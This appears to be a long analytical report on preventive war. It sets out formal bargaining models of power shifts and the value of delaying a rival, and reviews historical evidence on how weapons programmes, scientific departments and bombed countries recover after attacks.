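Tira (2013), in *D-Day+1*, an Israeli study of what should follow an attack on Iran, calls estimates of a two-to-four-year delay "essentially irrelevant". Tira argues that strikes need not destroy centrifuges so long as they undermine Iran's strategy. This is a fair warning against confusing T, the time until power shifts, with repair time, since a government that can rebuild in three years may decide not to. That possibility makes the delay harder to estimate, but the estimate still matters because an attacker who hopes its rival will give up needs to know what the attack is worth if the rival carries on.

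A small chance of a permanent stop also restores much of the standard model's result about patience. If an attack has a 5% chance of ending the rise for good and a 95% chance of delaying it by two periods, it is worth 0.66 to a state with a δ of 0.9, well short of 1.5. It is worth 2.18 to a state with a δ of 0.99, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the 5% chance of a permanent stop. A very patient government's decision could therefore depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Officials who favour an attack could easily raise their estimate from 1% to 5%, and anyone who disagreed would struggle to prove them wrong.

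A declining state may do better to delay its attack. Suppose the shift will come three periods later than in the main example, and an attack at any time would delay it by seven periods. Attacking at once means losing 1.5 now for a gain worth 1.10 today. The state does better to wait until the last moment, when the gain would just cover the loss. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe reach a similar conclusion about final wars. They find that if a rival's chance of getting a weapon grows over time, so does the value of attacking, and a state may put off war until the rival seems close, at the risk that the rival gets lucky and finishes early. Where the rise depends on knowledge, waiting also gives the rival longer to copy its designs and train more people, and both could shorten the delay that an attack would bring.

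### Published models in which both sides survive

In several published models, war can change the balance of power without settling it permanently. None includes the delay calculation, but each is relevant to one of its assumptions.

The nearest is Powell's own *Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power* (2012), which models a state that is consolidating, meaning that the government is gaining control over armed factions within its borders. According to the project summary on the grants database Grantome, consolidation creates a commitment problem like the one between states. Fighting often impedes consolidation and so delays the shift in power. In equilibrium, the factions fight when power is shifting rapidly and make deals when it is shifting slowly or not at all. If it starts to shift rapidly again, they fight again. Consolidation can happen without any fighting if it is slow enough.

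These results support treating war as a way to postpone a shift, and they suggest that the decision to attack will come up again when the delay runs out. Powell also finds that fighting now can reduce the total cost of fighting. The calculation above covers only a single attack, so it cannot account for either point. The mechanism behind these results suits civil wars better than weapons programmes, though. A government can hardly disarm militias or collect taxes in a province it is fighting over, so the war itself blocks consolidation, but engineers with a surviving design can often keep working on it during a war.

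*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2019) models war as a cause of the power shift instead of a way to hold it off. Each of two players has a share of military power, which is its chance of winning a war, and a share of political power, which is what it receives in peace. In each of two periods, the players learn the cost of war, a random number between 0 and 1, before deciding whether to attack. The winner takes that period's income, and its military and political shares both grow for the next period. The loser stays in the game with smaller shares.

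A player might have 60% of the military power and 30% of the political power. If it considered only the current period, it would attack whenever war cost less than 0.3, which happens 30% of the time. If war shifts the shares by half the maximum the model allows, a victory would raise the player's military share to 80% and its political share to 45%, while a defeat would lower them to 40% and 15%. A player that gives both periods equal weight would then attack whenever war cost less than about 0.33. Herrera and colleagues find that looking ahead usually makes players more aggressive, as it does here.

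This looks like the opposite of what happens when war only delays the shift, where looking further ahead adds little. The difference is that victory in their model gives the winner a larger share of power, which it keeps and can use to win again. A state that has only postponed its rival's rise is no stronger than before and will eventually lose its advantage.

Patience has its strongest effect in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016), which models any number of countries whose military strength changes partly at random and partly according to what they consume. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to all of them. When patience is limited, peace is easier to sustain if the countries are equally strong or if something preserves existing inequalities. Adding more countries has no consistent effect. The main result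 extends the standard model's finding about patience, whereas the value of a fixed delay levels off at gT as patience increases. Whether patient states are more dangerous therefore seems to depend on how long the effects of fighting last.

Yared's (2010) model includes both temporary and total wars, but for a different reason. The countries in it lack full information about each other and cannot commit themselves. Herrera and colleagues note that an aggressive country always starts the wars in this model, and does so when there is no public information, so we can learn little from it about a rise that both sides can see coming. They add that in Powell's 2013 model, the game continues after a war only if the war ends in a stalemate.

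### Limited attacks as a substitute for war

So far the declining state has had only one kind of attack to consider. Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, gives it three choices: accepting the rise, fighting a full preventive war, or using limited force that weakens the rival, which he calls hassling. He finds that when a rise is too fast for any peaceful bargain, hassling can prevent a full war and leave the states involved better off. His cases are Israel's 2007 strike on Syria, American involvement in Iraq between 1991 and 2003, and Russia's operations in Ukraine from 2014.

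In Powell's original example, a limited attack can remove the declining state's reason for all-out war. All-out war was worth 5.60 to that state and waiting at most 4.96. Suppose a limited attack permanently cuts the rise in the rival's chance of winning from 40 percentage points to 25. The declining state can then keep 0.56 per period after the shift, and waiting on the best terms is worth 6.04 before subtracting its losses from the attack. If those losses are less than 0.44, it prefers the limited attack to all-out war. The rival also does better, with 3.96 instead of the 2.40 it could expect from all-out war. This works because the attack makes the shift smaller. If the attack only postponed the full 40-point shift, the rival would still be on course for the same strength, and the reason for all-out war could return.

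Liu (2021), in *Hassling as Money Burning*, argues that low-level conflict can prevent a preventive war even when it is inconclusive. If damaging skirmishes would continue after a war, the winner would gain less from victory, so the declining state has less reason to start one. Low-level conflict can work this way without affecting the rival's strength, but both sides have to keep bearing the losses.

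The option of a limited attack may also affect whether the rise begins. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram finds that a state can end up worse off by becoming better at hassling. Its rival may become bolder, because it now expects a raid instead of an invasion. The state may also become more predictable and so lose the ability to get its way by bluffing about war. Schram suggests that Operation Desert Fox, the four-day American bombing of Iraq in 1998, emboldened Saddam by leading him to think that keeping inspectors out would probably bring more bombing. In Schram's account, Saddam then accepted a risk of invasion that he might otherwise have avoided.

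Desert Fox was probably not an attempt to slow Iraq's rise, however. Bas and Coe drop it from their data on preventive attacks because the nuclear sites that were hit were known to be inactive and the purpose was to punish Iraq for breaking the terms imposed after the Gulf War. Saddam could still have learned from it to expect bombing instead of invasion, since that lesson depended on what the United States did, whatever its motive. An attack with a low K looks attractive in the delay calculation. But if Schram is right, a rival that knows K is low may invest more in the programme the attack is meant to stop.

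## When the rise cannot be stopped at all

An attack that does not delay the rival's rise has no value in the delay formula. The declining state incurs K, and its rival still grows strong on the same date. The size of the shift therefore does not affect the decision, because the attack is equally futile whether the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by 10 percentage points or by 60.

A state that cannot stop a rival's rise can still have reasons to fight while it is the stronger side. Powell's declining state, for instance, fights for a stake that it would keep for good. Such a war can be worth fighting even if it does nothing to limit the rival's strength, because the winner gains something that the rival cannot take back once it is stronger.

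### What a war can still win

Suppose the rival's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.7 in the second period and nothing can stop it. If the winner of a war keeps the stake for good, fighting at once is still worth 5.60 to the declining state, as in Powell's version. If instead both states survive and the rival can reopen the settlement, then from the second period on they bargain at the new odds over the four-fifths of the stake that the war left intact. The declining state keeps 44% of that remainder, whichever side won the war.

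| | First period | All later periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight, and the winner keeps the stake for good | 0.56 | 5.04 | 5.60 |
| Fight, and the rival reopens the settlement | 0.56 | 3.17 | 3.73 |
| Keep the peace on ordinary terms | 0.76 | 3.96 | 4.72 |
| Keep the peace on the best terms available | 1.00 | 3.96 | 4.96 |

If the rival can reopen the settlement, war leaves the declining state worse off in every period. A bigger shift does not change this, since the new odds apply whether or not there has been a war.

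Most wars would fall between these cases. Suppose the winner can hold part of the stake permanently, while the two states bargain over the rest again in the second period. With these numbers, the secure part has to be about two-thirds of the stake before the declining state prefers war to the best terms its rival can offer. If the rival offers nothing extra, a little over half is enough.

Rome's destruction of Carthage is an extreme example of freezing benefits. Rome had taken Carthage's fleet and overseas territory in 201 BC, but the city grew rich again. In 146 BC Rome razed it and enslaved the survivors, leaving no Carthaginian state to challenge the settlement. Defensible territory can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. The Soviet Union re-equipped Syria's army, which attacked the heights in 1973. Israel drove it back and still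 holds most of the territory.

The peace imposed on Germany in 1919 did not keep it weak for long. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned an air force and kept German troops out of the Rhineland. But Germany still had its population, most of its industry and many trained officers. After rearming, it sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and took back Alsace-Lorraine in 1940. A government that had foreseen this in 1914 could not have counted on permanent gains when deciding whether to fight.

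The kind of strength the rival is acquiring also affects whether a gain will last. High ground helps against tanks, but a rival with its first nuclear weapon could try to reverse the gain by threatening a city.

Victory could also make the winner stronger, as it does in Herrera and colleagues' model. A declining state might capture territory or industry that offsets its rival's rise, even though the rise continues. The advantage lasts only while the rival cannot take those assets back.

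### When the rise is slow

A rise that nobody can stop may also be gradual, and the usual view is that gradual shifts are safe. Leventoğlu and Slantchev write that a shift has to be rapid to cause war, because otherwise the two sides can adjust as it happens. The rising state extracts a series of small concessions, none worth fighting over.

Krainin (2017) showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist. The declining state compares fighting now with everything it stands to lose later, and many small losses can add up to a large one.

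Suppose the rival's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7 by two percentage points a period, so the shift takes twenty periods, and both states are patient, with δ at 0.99. The whole stream of stakes is then worth 100. Fighting at once gives the declining state 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56. After twenty periods the rival will be able to claim 0.56 per period permanently, which is worth 45.8 today. Even if the rival took nothing until then, waiting would be worth at most 54.2 to the declining state, so it fights.

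Powell's condition, applied to one period at a time, would not predict this, because it requires a jump of about 25 points and no single step here is larger than two. The result requires patience. At a δ of 0.9, the same twenty-period rise gives the declining state no reason to fight, because the worst of it is too far away.

The two views differ partly because they concern different sources of power. The argument about small concessions comes from a model by Fearon in which territory is the source of strength, so the rising state grows only as fast as its rival cedes territory. In Krainin's case, the growth has another source, so the declining state cannot slow it by refusing a concession.

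A slow rise based on knowledge would usually be of this second kind. But the 56 in the example is again the value of a war whose winner keeps the stake for good. If the rival can reopen the settlement, war prevents none of the twenty small losses, so their sum gives the declining state no more reason to fight than the one large loss did. If a lasting victory is possible, a slow rise gives the declining state years to attempt it, but its chance of winning falls from 70% to 50% in the first ten periods.

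### Why a futile attack is also an empty threat

So far, this report has treated the rise as something neither state chooses. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study a rise that a government chooses. If its arms programme is fully visible, the threat of an attack can deter it. If the programme might go undetected, the government may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only once it is in place, and its adversary may then attack on suspicion.

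Debs and Monteiro's (2016) online appendix to *Known Unknowns* gives the exact conditions. The rival can spend resources to arm, and it becomes stronger one period later unless the other state attacks first. If the rival arms, the other state may receive a warning, but it never receives a false one. It then attacks or makes an offer. Both states survive a war and return to bargaining with their old odds of winning, so war freezes the balance of power but does not settle how the benefits are divided.

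In their two-period version, with the report's usual numbers, the rival would gain 0.9 × 0.32 = 0.288 from arming, and the declining state would lose the same amount. An attack wastes 0.2, less than that loss, so the declining state would attack if it knew the rival was arming. If arming costs the rival 0.1, the rival is deterred as long as its chance of escaping notice, multiplied by 0.288, is no more than 0.1. That requires a detection rate of at least about 65%.

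Below that rate, both states have to be unpredictable. If the rival always armed, the declining state would always attack, which would make arming pointless. But if the rival never armed, the declining state would never attack without a warning, and arming would be tempting again.

| Chance of detecting the programme | Rival arms | War | Share of wars against a rival that had not armed |
|---|---|---|---|
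| 30% | 76% | 62% | 19% |
| 50% | 82% | 59% | 9% |
| 65.3% or more | Never | Never | – |

Better detection makes war less likely and raises the share of wars that are justified by the facts. The percentages depend on the numbers chosen and are not estimates.

The Iraq war of 2003, Debs and Monteiro's main case, is open to dispute. A reader's comment below Kocher's essay quotes the political scientist David Lake, who asks where the uncertainty was, given that everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. The objection has some force, because the model assumes that officials weigh probabilities, and officials who are certain and wrong are not doing that. But they could be so wrong only because Iraq's programmes were hard to observe, so the case still supports the broader claim that poor visibility is dangerous.

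Debs and Monteiro also consider a version that goes on forever, in which a war prevents the rival from arming for N periods. If the rival is sure to try again, their condition for an attack to be worthwhile is the delay formula with N + 1 in place of T and the one-off cost set at 0.2. The extra period is there because a war always destroys the investment under way, so the rival has to start over even when N is zero and it can do so at once.

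Because of that extra period, the model has no case in which war leaves the gain untouched. We can add one by setting the value of an attack to zero. The declining state would then lose 0.2 by attacking and save nothing, so it would hold back even after an unmistakable warning. Knowing this, the rival arms whenever the gain exceeds the cost, and doesn't need to hide that it is arming. Debs and Monteiro find the same outcome when war is possible but its losses would be too great: the rival arms and the other state does not attack.

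Visibility therefore prevents arming only if there is something an attack could destroy. Kocher applies the theory to a Chinese navy able to operate worldwide, which would take decades to build and would be easy to see, and concludes that the United States could deter it. The argument fits shipyards and half-built carriers, which an attack could destroy, but not a design already copied to a dozen places, even if the copying was done openly.

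Copying is cheap and usually not done in full view, and both make deterrence harder in cases where an attack would still work. In the version of the model with no final period, the rival bears the arming cost once and benefits in every later period, so detection has to be much more reliable. With an arming cost of 0.1, deterrence requires a detection rate of about 97%, compared with 65% in the two-period version. If copying a file cut the cost to 0.01, the rate would have to be about 99.7%, which no intelligence service could promise for a file transfer.

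Secrecy thus has opposite effects depending on whether an attack could still take the gain away. If it could, hidden copying makes war on mere suspicion more likely. If it could not, a declining state that understands this has no reason to attack, however suspicious it is. The most dangerous case is probably a declining state that wrongly believes it can destroy a capability, because it has a motive to attack on suspicion even though the attack would achieve nothing.

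A declining state that could conquer its rival can still believably threaten war, because in the first table a war with lasting results was worth 5.60 and peace on ordinary terms 4.72. A state that can threaten only air raids is in a much weaker position against a rise that air raids cannot affect.

### Whether a rising state can give up its advantage

The rising state may be able to stop its own rise even if the declining state cannot. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a state that fears a preventive war does not make itself weaker. In his model, states bargain over both territory and the capabilities that decide who would win a war. He proves that war never occurs in a two-period game with full information, however large or fast the shift would have been.

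In the running example, with δ at 0.9, the rival does not have to give up much. It concedes the whole stake in the first period, as before, and also cuts its future strength so that its chance of winning rises to 61% instead of 70%. The declining state can then expect as much from waiting as from fighting. The rival gets 4.4, compared with 2.4 from a war, so it is better off making the cut.

Chadefaux's best historical case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States had alarmed Britain by announcing that it would build a navy "second to none". The treaty limited the American fleet and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux argues that many more such cases exist than the record contains, because states often avoid building what they expect would provoke a war. That is plausible, but such restraint leaves little evidence, which makes the theory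 difficult to test.

The treaty was credible because everyone could see that the scrapped battleships were gone, and replacing them would take years. The United States kept its naval architects and their drawings, but these could not take the place of ships in a war.

Chadefaux lists knowledge with morale, training and experience as things that are "typically impossible to give up or transfer". But he argues that they matter mainly in combination with material resources. He notes that Luxembourg will never rival Russia militarily, whatever its technology. He concludes that a state can make up for knowledge it cannot surrender by surrendering more of something else.

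He suggests a formula in which power equals M^a × I^(1−a), where M stands for material capabilities and I for immaterial ones. If a state's knowledge doubles and the two count equally, so that a is 0.5, halving its material capabilities returns its power to the original level. If a is only 0.2, the state has to give up fifteen-sixteenths of them. In theory, some material reduction can always offset the gain, but the more a state's power depends on knowledge, the closer that reduction comes to disarmament.

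The state could also rebuild what it gave up. A promise to stay weak can be relied on only for about as long as rebuilding would take, and a state that kept the designs might rebuild quickly. Deleting the designs would not help much, because neither inspectors nor an attacker could confirm that every copy was gone, and the engineers would still remember a lot.

A more promising offer would be to limit a physical input needed to use the knowledge. Chadefaux reads the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 partly in this way. France and Germany put two industries essential to war under a common authority, which could detect a violation early, though it could not physically force either country to comply. The equivalent would be enrichment plants for a nuclear programme and chips for AI models. This works only if the input is scarce and slow to replace.

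Chadefaux also finds cases in which states that can bargain over power still go to war, and several of them fit knowledge closely:

- Some capabilities cannot be cut to size. A state either has its first nuclear weapon or does not, so it may be able to offer only too little or too much.
- The source of power may also be a source of income. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours, and a technology with both civilian and military uses raises the same difficulty. If the rising state cares less about the future than its rival does, it may refuse the large concession needed today.
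- A state that weakens itself to satisfy one neighbour is also weaker against all the others. In a three-country version of the model, this cost can be large enough to make war the better choice.

A rising state with a new weapon design could share it with the declining state and still keep its own copy. In Chadefaux's model, by contrast, states divide a fixed stock of capabilities, so whatever one gains the other loses. The rising state cannot prove that it has forgotten the design, but the declining state can test whether the design it receives works. If both then build the weapon, the rising state's chance of winning might settle below 61%, the level at which war stops being worthwhile for the declining state.

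Sharing has drawbacks. The rising state gives up most of the advantage it worked for, the design could leak to others, and a document may be of little use without people who know how to apply it. The declining state would also need time to build the weapon, and its rival would be ahead until then.

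## What survives when buildings and people are lost

A state that receives someone else's weapon design needs people who can work from it. So does a state whose own designs survive an air raid, but the raid may have killed some of those people.

Dennis's partial list of what a country needs to build a nuclear weapon includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, a test site, money, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. Bombing rarely damages money or institutions directly. Most of the other items, along with the documents, fall under five headings.

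| Part | How an attack damages it | How the owner replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Bombs and fire wreck them, or block the way into underground halls | Builders repair them or put up new ones, or the work moves to existing buildings |
| Equipment | Blast, fire, power failure or sabotage breaks it | The owner buys standard machines again, but may have to make specialised ones from scratch |
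| Materials | An attack buries, scatters or contaminates a stock, if the attacker knows where it is | Crews dig it out, or a working plant produces more |
| Trained people | An attack kills or injures them, or frightens them into leaving | Survivors teach recruits, or recruits relearn the work by trial and error |
| Documents and files | An attack destroys the copies at one site | Staff restore them from another copy, or rewrite what they remember |

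Losing both machines and operators can cause a longer delay than losing either alone, because recruits need machines to train on. Suppose a state needs two years to replace a plant's machines and three years to train new operators. A raid that destroys only the machines stops work for two years. One that kills only the operators stops it for three, since recruits can train on the surviving machines. A raid that does both stops work for five years, because training can't begin until the new machines arrive. If the state had a second team of operators at another site, that delay would fall to two years.

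In this scheme, AI model weights count as files and chips count as equipment. If no other copy of a file exists, recovery depends on who is still alive and what they remember.

### What German universities lost

The best evidence comparing the loss of people with the loss of buildings comes from German-speaking universities, which suffered both within about twelve years. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars and political opponents. During the Second World War, Allied bombing wrecked many of the buildings where the remaining scholars worked. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) treats the dismissals and the bombing as natural experiments, meaning events outside the departments' control that hit some of them much harder than others.

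Some science departments lost nobody in the dismissals, while a few lost more than half their scientists. The bombing was also very uneven, because aircraft of the time could not reliably hit or spare a particular institute. A department's losses therefore had little to do with whether its research was already getting better or worse, so researchers can compare how scientific output changed in departments with large and small losses.

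Waldinger finds that losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and that the effect of the dismissals was still visible in 1980, nearly fifty years later. Losing 10% of its buildings and facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that reduction did not persist. If output followed a bell curve, the first loss would move an average department from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, and the second would move it to the 48th. Losing leading scientists did the most harm, probably in part because good researchers are less willing to join a department after its best people have gone.

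The dismissals left the libraries largely intact, so the departments still had journals and textbooks, including much of what their former colleagues had written. These did not make up for losing the colleagues. Knowledge survives an attack only if there are still usable copies or enough of the people who understood it, and for research at the frontier, copies don't seem to be enough. Whoever killed Iranian nuclear scientists presumably expected that written records would not fully replace them.

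There are two reasons to be careful in applying this to a weapons programme. First, university departments produce new discoveries, whereas a bombed programme mostly has to repeat work it has already done, and written instructions should help more with that. Second, many of the dismissed scientists took their knowledge elsewhere, so Germany's permanent loss helped its enemies. Hans Bethe lost a post at Tübingen in 1933 and ten years later was running the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

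The finding about buildings may not carry over to modern laboratories either, because many fields now depend on expensive equipment to a degree that was rare in the 1930s. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes research on explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a substantial and persistent fall in output, while those who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly. An apparatus that a team has spent ten years adjusting contains a good deal of the team's knowledge, so it can't be bought off the shelf and is harder to replace than a lecture hall or a desk.

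### Could the world forget how to build a nuclear weapon?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to a common view. They accept that much of the codified knowledge is now permanently public, but argue that tacit knowledge can die out if nobody practises it. If all design and production stopped for long enough, say two generations, nobody would be left to teach the work. A state that wanted the weapons back would then have to go through something like inventing them again.

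The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws part of its evidence from the history of Los Alamos. By April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber could explain the idea of an atomic bomb to new recruits in five lectures. Some very good physicists expected the rest to be simple. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first staffing plan provided for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

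The Los Alamos laboratory ran into one practical problem after another. No army or navy gun was suitable for firing two pieces of uranium together, so the laboratory had to design its own. Plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples tested earlier, and in July 1944 the laboratory abandoned the plutonium bomb design it had been working on. The replacement required explosives moulded without cracks or bubbles, to a precision that nobody had needed before. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that technological skill mattered as much as knowledge of nuclear physics.

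This history clearly shows that knowing the physics was not enough. It is weaker evidence that the missing part was tacit knowledge, because some of what Los Alamos lacked in 1943 was ordinary information, such as the properties of reactor plutonium. Once someone had measured these, they could write them down for others to use.

More relevant evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of the nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said that even the best left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy actually released came within 25% of it. Deciding when to trust the program took judgement, which younger designers learned over years of working alongside older ones. One designer had tried to put all this into a classified textbook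 but failed because it was "too dynamic". Some manufacturing also relied on judgement. For one warhead, technicians had to clean all the oxide from a metal surface before bonding another metal to it, and checking the result by eye worked better than any instrument they tried.

Designers had some reason to describe their work this way. In the early 1990s their governments had stopped nuclear testing and might have made the ban permanent, and the claim that no computer could replace the designers' skill was a good argument for keeping both the tests and the designers. Their accounts could still be true, and the failed textbook in particular is hard to explain if all the knowledge was explicit.

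MacKenzie and Spinardi note that by 1995 five countries besides the United States had tested nuclear weapons, and three more were widely thought to have, or to have had, the ability to build them. This seems to count against their theory that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge passed from person to person, since governments tried hard to stop weapons scientists from moving between countries. They reply that even the Soviet Union and Britain, which both tried to copy an American design, ended up doing something closer to reinvention. Judging by the record, though, countries that try to reinvent the weapons usually succeed.

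### Objections to uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi make three concessions. Earlier programmes have shown roughly how hard the task is, so a newcomer starts with better information than Los Alamos had. People can acquire some of the relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or other military work, which would continue after the weapons had gone. And there may be simpler routes to a crude but workable bomb. The last concession seems to me the most damaging to their argument, because most of what the designers said about judgement concerned compact, reliable, highly efficient warheads. A government that wanted only a few crude bombs could manage with much less judgement of that kind.

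Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded in about three years. However, they never had to build anything, and when they wanted to test an idea, the laboratory's experts worked out what the test would have shown and told them. The experiment is good evidence that competent people can recover a basic design from public information. It doesn't show how long the three physicists would have needed to turn their design into a working bomb, the stage where Los Alamos had most of its trouble.

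The United States later lost the ability to make a classified warhead material code-named Fogbank. It had last made the material around 1989, and when it needed more in the 2000s, it had dismantled the plant and few of the people who had worked there were left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old records, but the material did not come out right. They eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which nobody at the time had known was important. The country had lost an essential part of the process in less than twenty years despite its excellent nuclear records, though it took years rather than decades to recover it.

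Uninvention also needs a very long interruption, which an air raid cannot impose, because a government that wants its weapon back will keep its surviving engineers together and have recruits work beside them as soon as it can. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex. The materials, skills and institutions that hold the complex together must also be dismantled, people must stop seeing the weapons as valuable, and new forms of governance must take over. Ritchie is writing about disarmament, where the owner has agreed to these changes.

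### How quickly defeated countries recover

*The Costs of Major Wars* (1977), by the political scientists A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, found that the countries defeated in the two world wars returned to their prewar path of economic growth after about 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler projected each country's prewar growth as if there had been no war, and compared the projection with what happened. The losers fell far behind at first, then grew faster than before until they caught up with the projection. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the phoenix factor.

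A defeated country that returns to its projected path has done more than recover what it lost, because its rise is no longer delayed, whereas in the delay calculation it rises T periods late. Suppose the country needs twenty years to return to that path. If it would have overtaken the winner five years after the war, the war may delay this by up to fifteen years. If it would have overtaken the winner in year 25, it still does, and the war has not delayed it. On this evidence, preventive war looks like a particularly poor way to stop a slow economic rise, unless the winner holds the loser back after the war.

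The finding depends on which countries are in the sample. Organski and Kugler studied mainly industrial powers. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013) covers the most severe international and civil wars after 1920, and its results are more mixed. Populations recovered in every country, and some overtook the level that pre-war growth implied. The economies of the most developed countries rebounded as the phoenix factor predicts, but those of poorer countries often recovered only in part, and some of the poorest countries stayed poor. A plausible reason is that bombing leaves behind educated workers, functioning institutions and experience of running the lost industries, and rich countries had more of all three.

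American bombing in 1945 destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities, yet by 1960 the typical bombed city had regained its former size relative to other cities. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, used newly digitised records to study Hiroshima, the extreme case, and found that the city's internal structure recovered within five years. In their model, people and businesses wanted to be in the centre because they expected others to be there too. The model also allows an outcome in which the centre never recovers because nobody expects anyone else to return. Hiroshima's recovery was therefore not automatic, even though nothing about the location had changed.

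City-wide figures can hide lasting local losses. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* finds that the Tokyo neighbourhoods that burned in the firebombing still had slightly worse social and economic outcomes decades after the war, although the city as a whole had recovered. The effects vary from year to year.

### From national recovery to a single programme

These studies show that a country with an educated population can rebuild almost anything, given time and peace. A government planning a preventive war should probably not count on destruction alone to keep a developed rival weak.

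National recovery figures are much less useful for estimating how long one weapons programme would take to rebuild, because they average over thousands of substitutions. An economy that has lost a steelworks can import steel or grow by making something else, and its total output recovers either way. An enrichment programme that has lost its centrifuges cannot make up for them by producing other goods, and a single part with no substitute may delay it for years.

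The programme may also never return, even if the economy recovers, for reasons that growth rates don't measure. Germany and Japan both did some wartime research on nuclear weapons, and by 1960 both had largely recovered economically, but neither had a bomb. They had lost the war and been occupied by foreign troops, and their new governments relied on an American security guarantee. Germany's leading rocket engineers had gone to work for the United States.

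A weapons programme can also advance while the rest of the country deteriorates, because it takes up a small part of the country's resources and a determined government can protect it. North Korea went through a famine in the 1990s and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. So a slow national recovery is poor evidence that a programme will be slow to recover.

Most of the bombed cities and defeated countries in these studies rebuilt in peacetime. Hiroshima was not bombed again while it rebuilt, but a state rebuilding a weapons plant may be attacked again to stop it.

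### When rebuilding is faster than building

The first attempt at a technology includes time spent on ideas that fail. Los Alamos worked for more than a year on a plutonium bomb design that could not have worked, and a team that knows this will not repeat the mistake. Surviving knowledge therefore saves the most time where the first attempt was mostly spent finding things out.

Suppose two programmes each took eight years. The first spent five years on trial and error and three on construction, while the second spent two on trial and error and six on construction. An attack destroys both plants on the day they are due to open, but the staff and files survive. The first can rebuild in about three years. The second needs about six, although it has lost no knowledge either. If a period is a year, neither delay is long enough for the declining state in the earlier example, which needed a delay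 of seven periods to cover a cost of 1.5.

If the experienced staff die and only the files survive, their successors must repeat some of the trial and error. How much depends on what the staff wrote down. Records of failures are particularly useful, but people are less likely to keep them than records of the final design. Recruits who start soon after the attack can still question retired engineers and inspect damaged machines. Those who start twenty years later may have only the documents, as the Fogbank engineers found.

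Surviving materials shorten the work further. A stock of enriched uranium, for instance, represents years of a plant's output, so a state that still has its stock can resume its programme before rebuilding the plant's full capacity. Replacement machines may also be better than the old ones, especially if the programme had been stuck with an early model.

A second plant can take longer to build than the first, even if every drawing and every engineer survive. The state may have to put the new plant underground or build it in secret, which adds construction work and makes it harder for engineers at different sites to talk to each other. It may have lost specialised equipment that its staff spent years adjusting. If it bought the original equipment abroad and no foreign supplier will sell to it again, it has to learn to make parts it previously bought.

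## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) compared 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks achieved less, often because the bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were.

### A small and selective record

The 16 attacks provide less evidence than their number suggests, because only two came in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007, and many of the others hit the same place more than once. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several Allied attempts to stop a single Norwegian plant from supplying heavy water to Germany's wartime nuclear programme. A commando raid failed in 1942, bombers set production back by a few months in 1943, and saboteurs sank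 a ferry carrying heavy water and equipment away from the plant in 1944. During their war in the 1980s, Iran slightly damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr. In 1991 the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites, but many bombs missed, and some facilities escaped because American planners did not know about them. Excluding attacks on states that already had the bomb, all of Fuhrmann's cases involve the programmes of just four countries, Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria, none of which was a democracy at the time.

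Governments have also planned attacks and then held back. The Kennedy administration considered striking China's programme in the early 1960s, and India came close to bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the attacks that states made or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. They found that fear of what the other side would do with a bomb drove these decisions, and that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did little to deter them. In the delay calculation's terms, governments seem to respond more to g, the loss they expect from the power shift, than to K, the loss they expect from attacking. Exceptions include India, which according to Fuhrmann held back over Kahuta partly because it expected international condemnation.

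Attackers have mostly picked easy targets, so future attackers should probably expect even shorter delays than the modest ones on record. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel struck. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) warned that Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have other undiscovered ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild fairly quickly without foreign suppliers.

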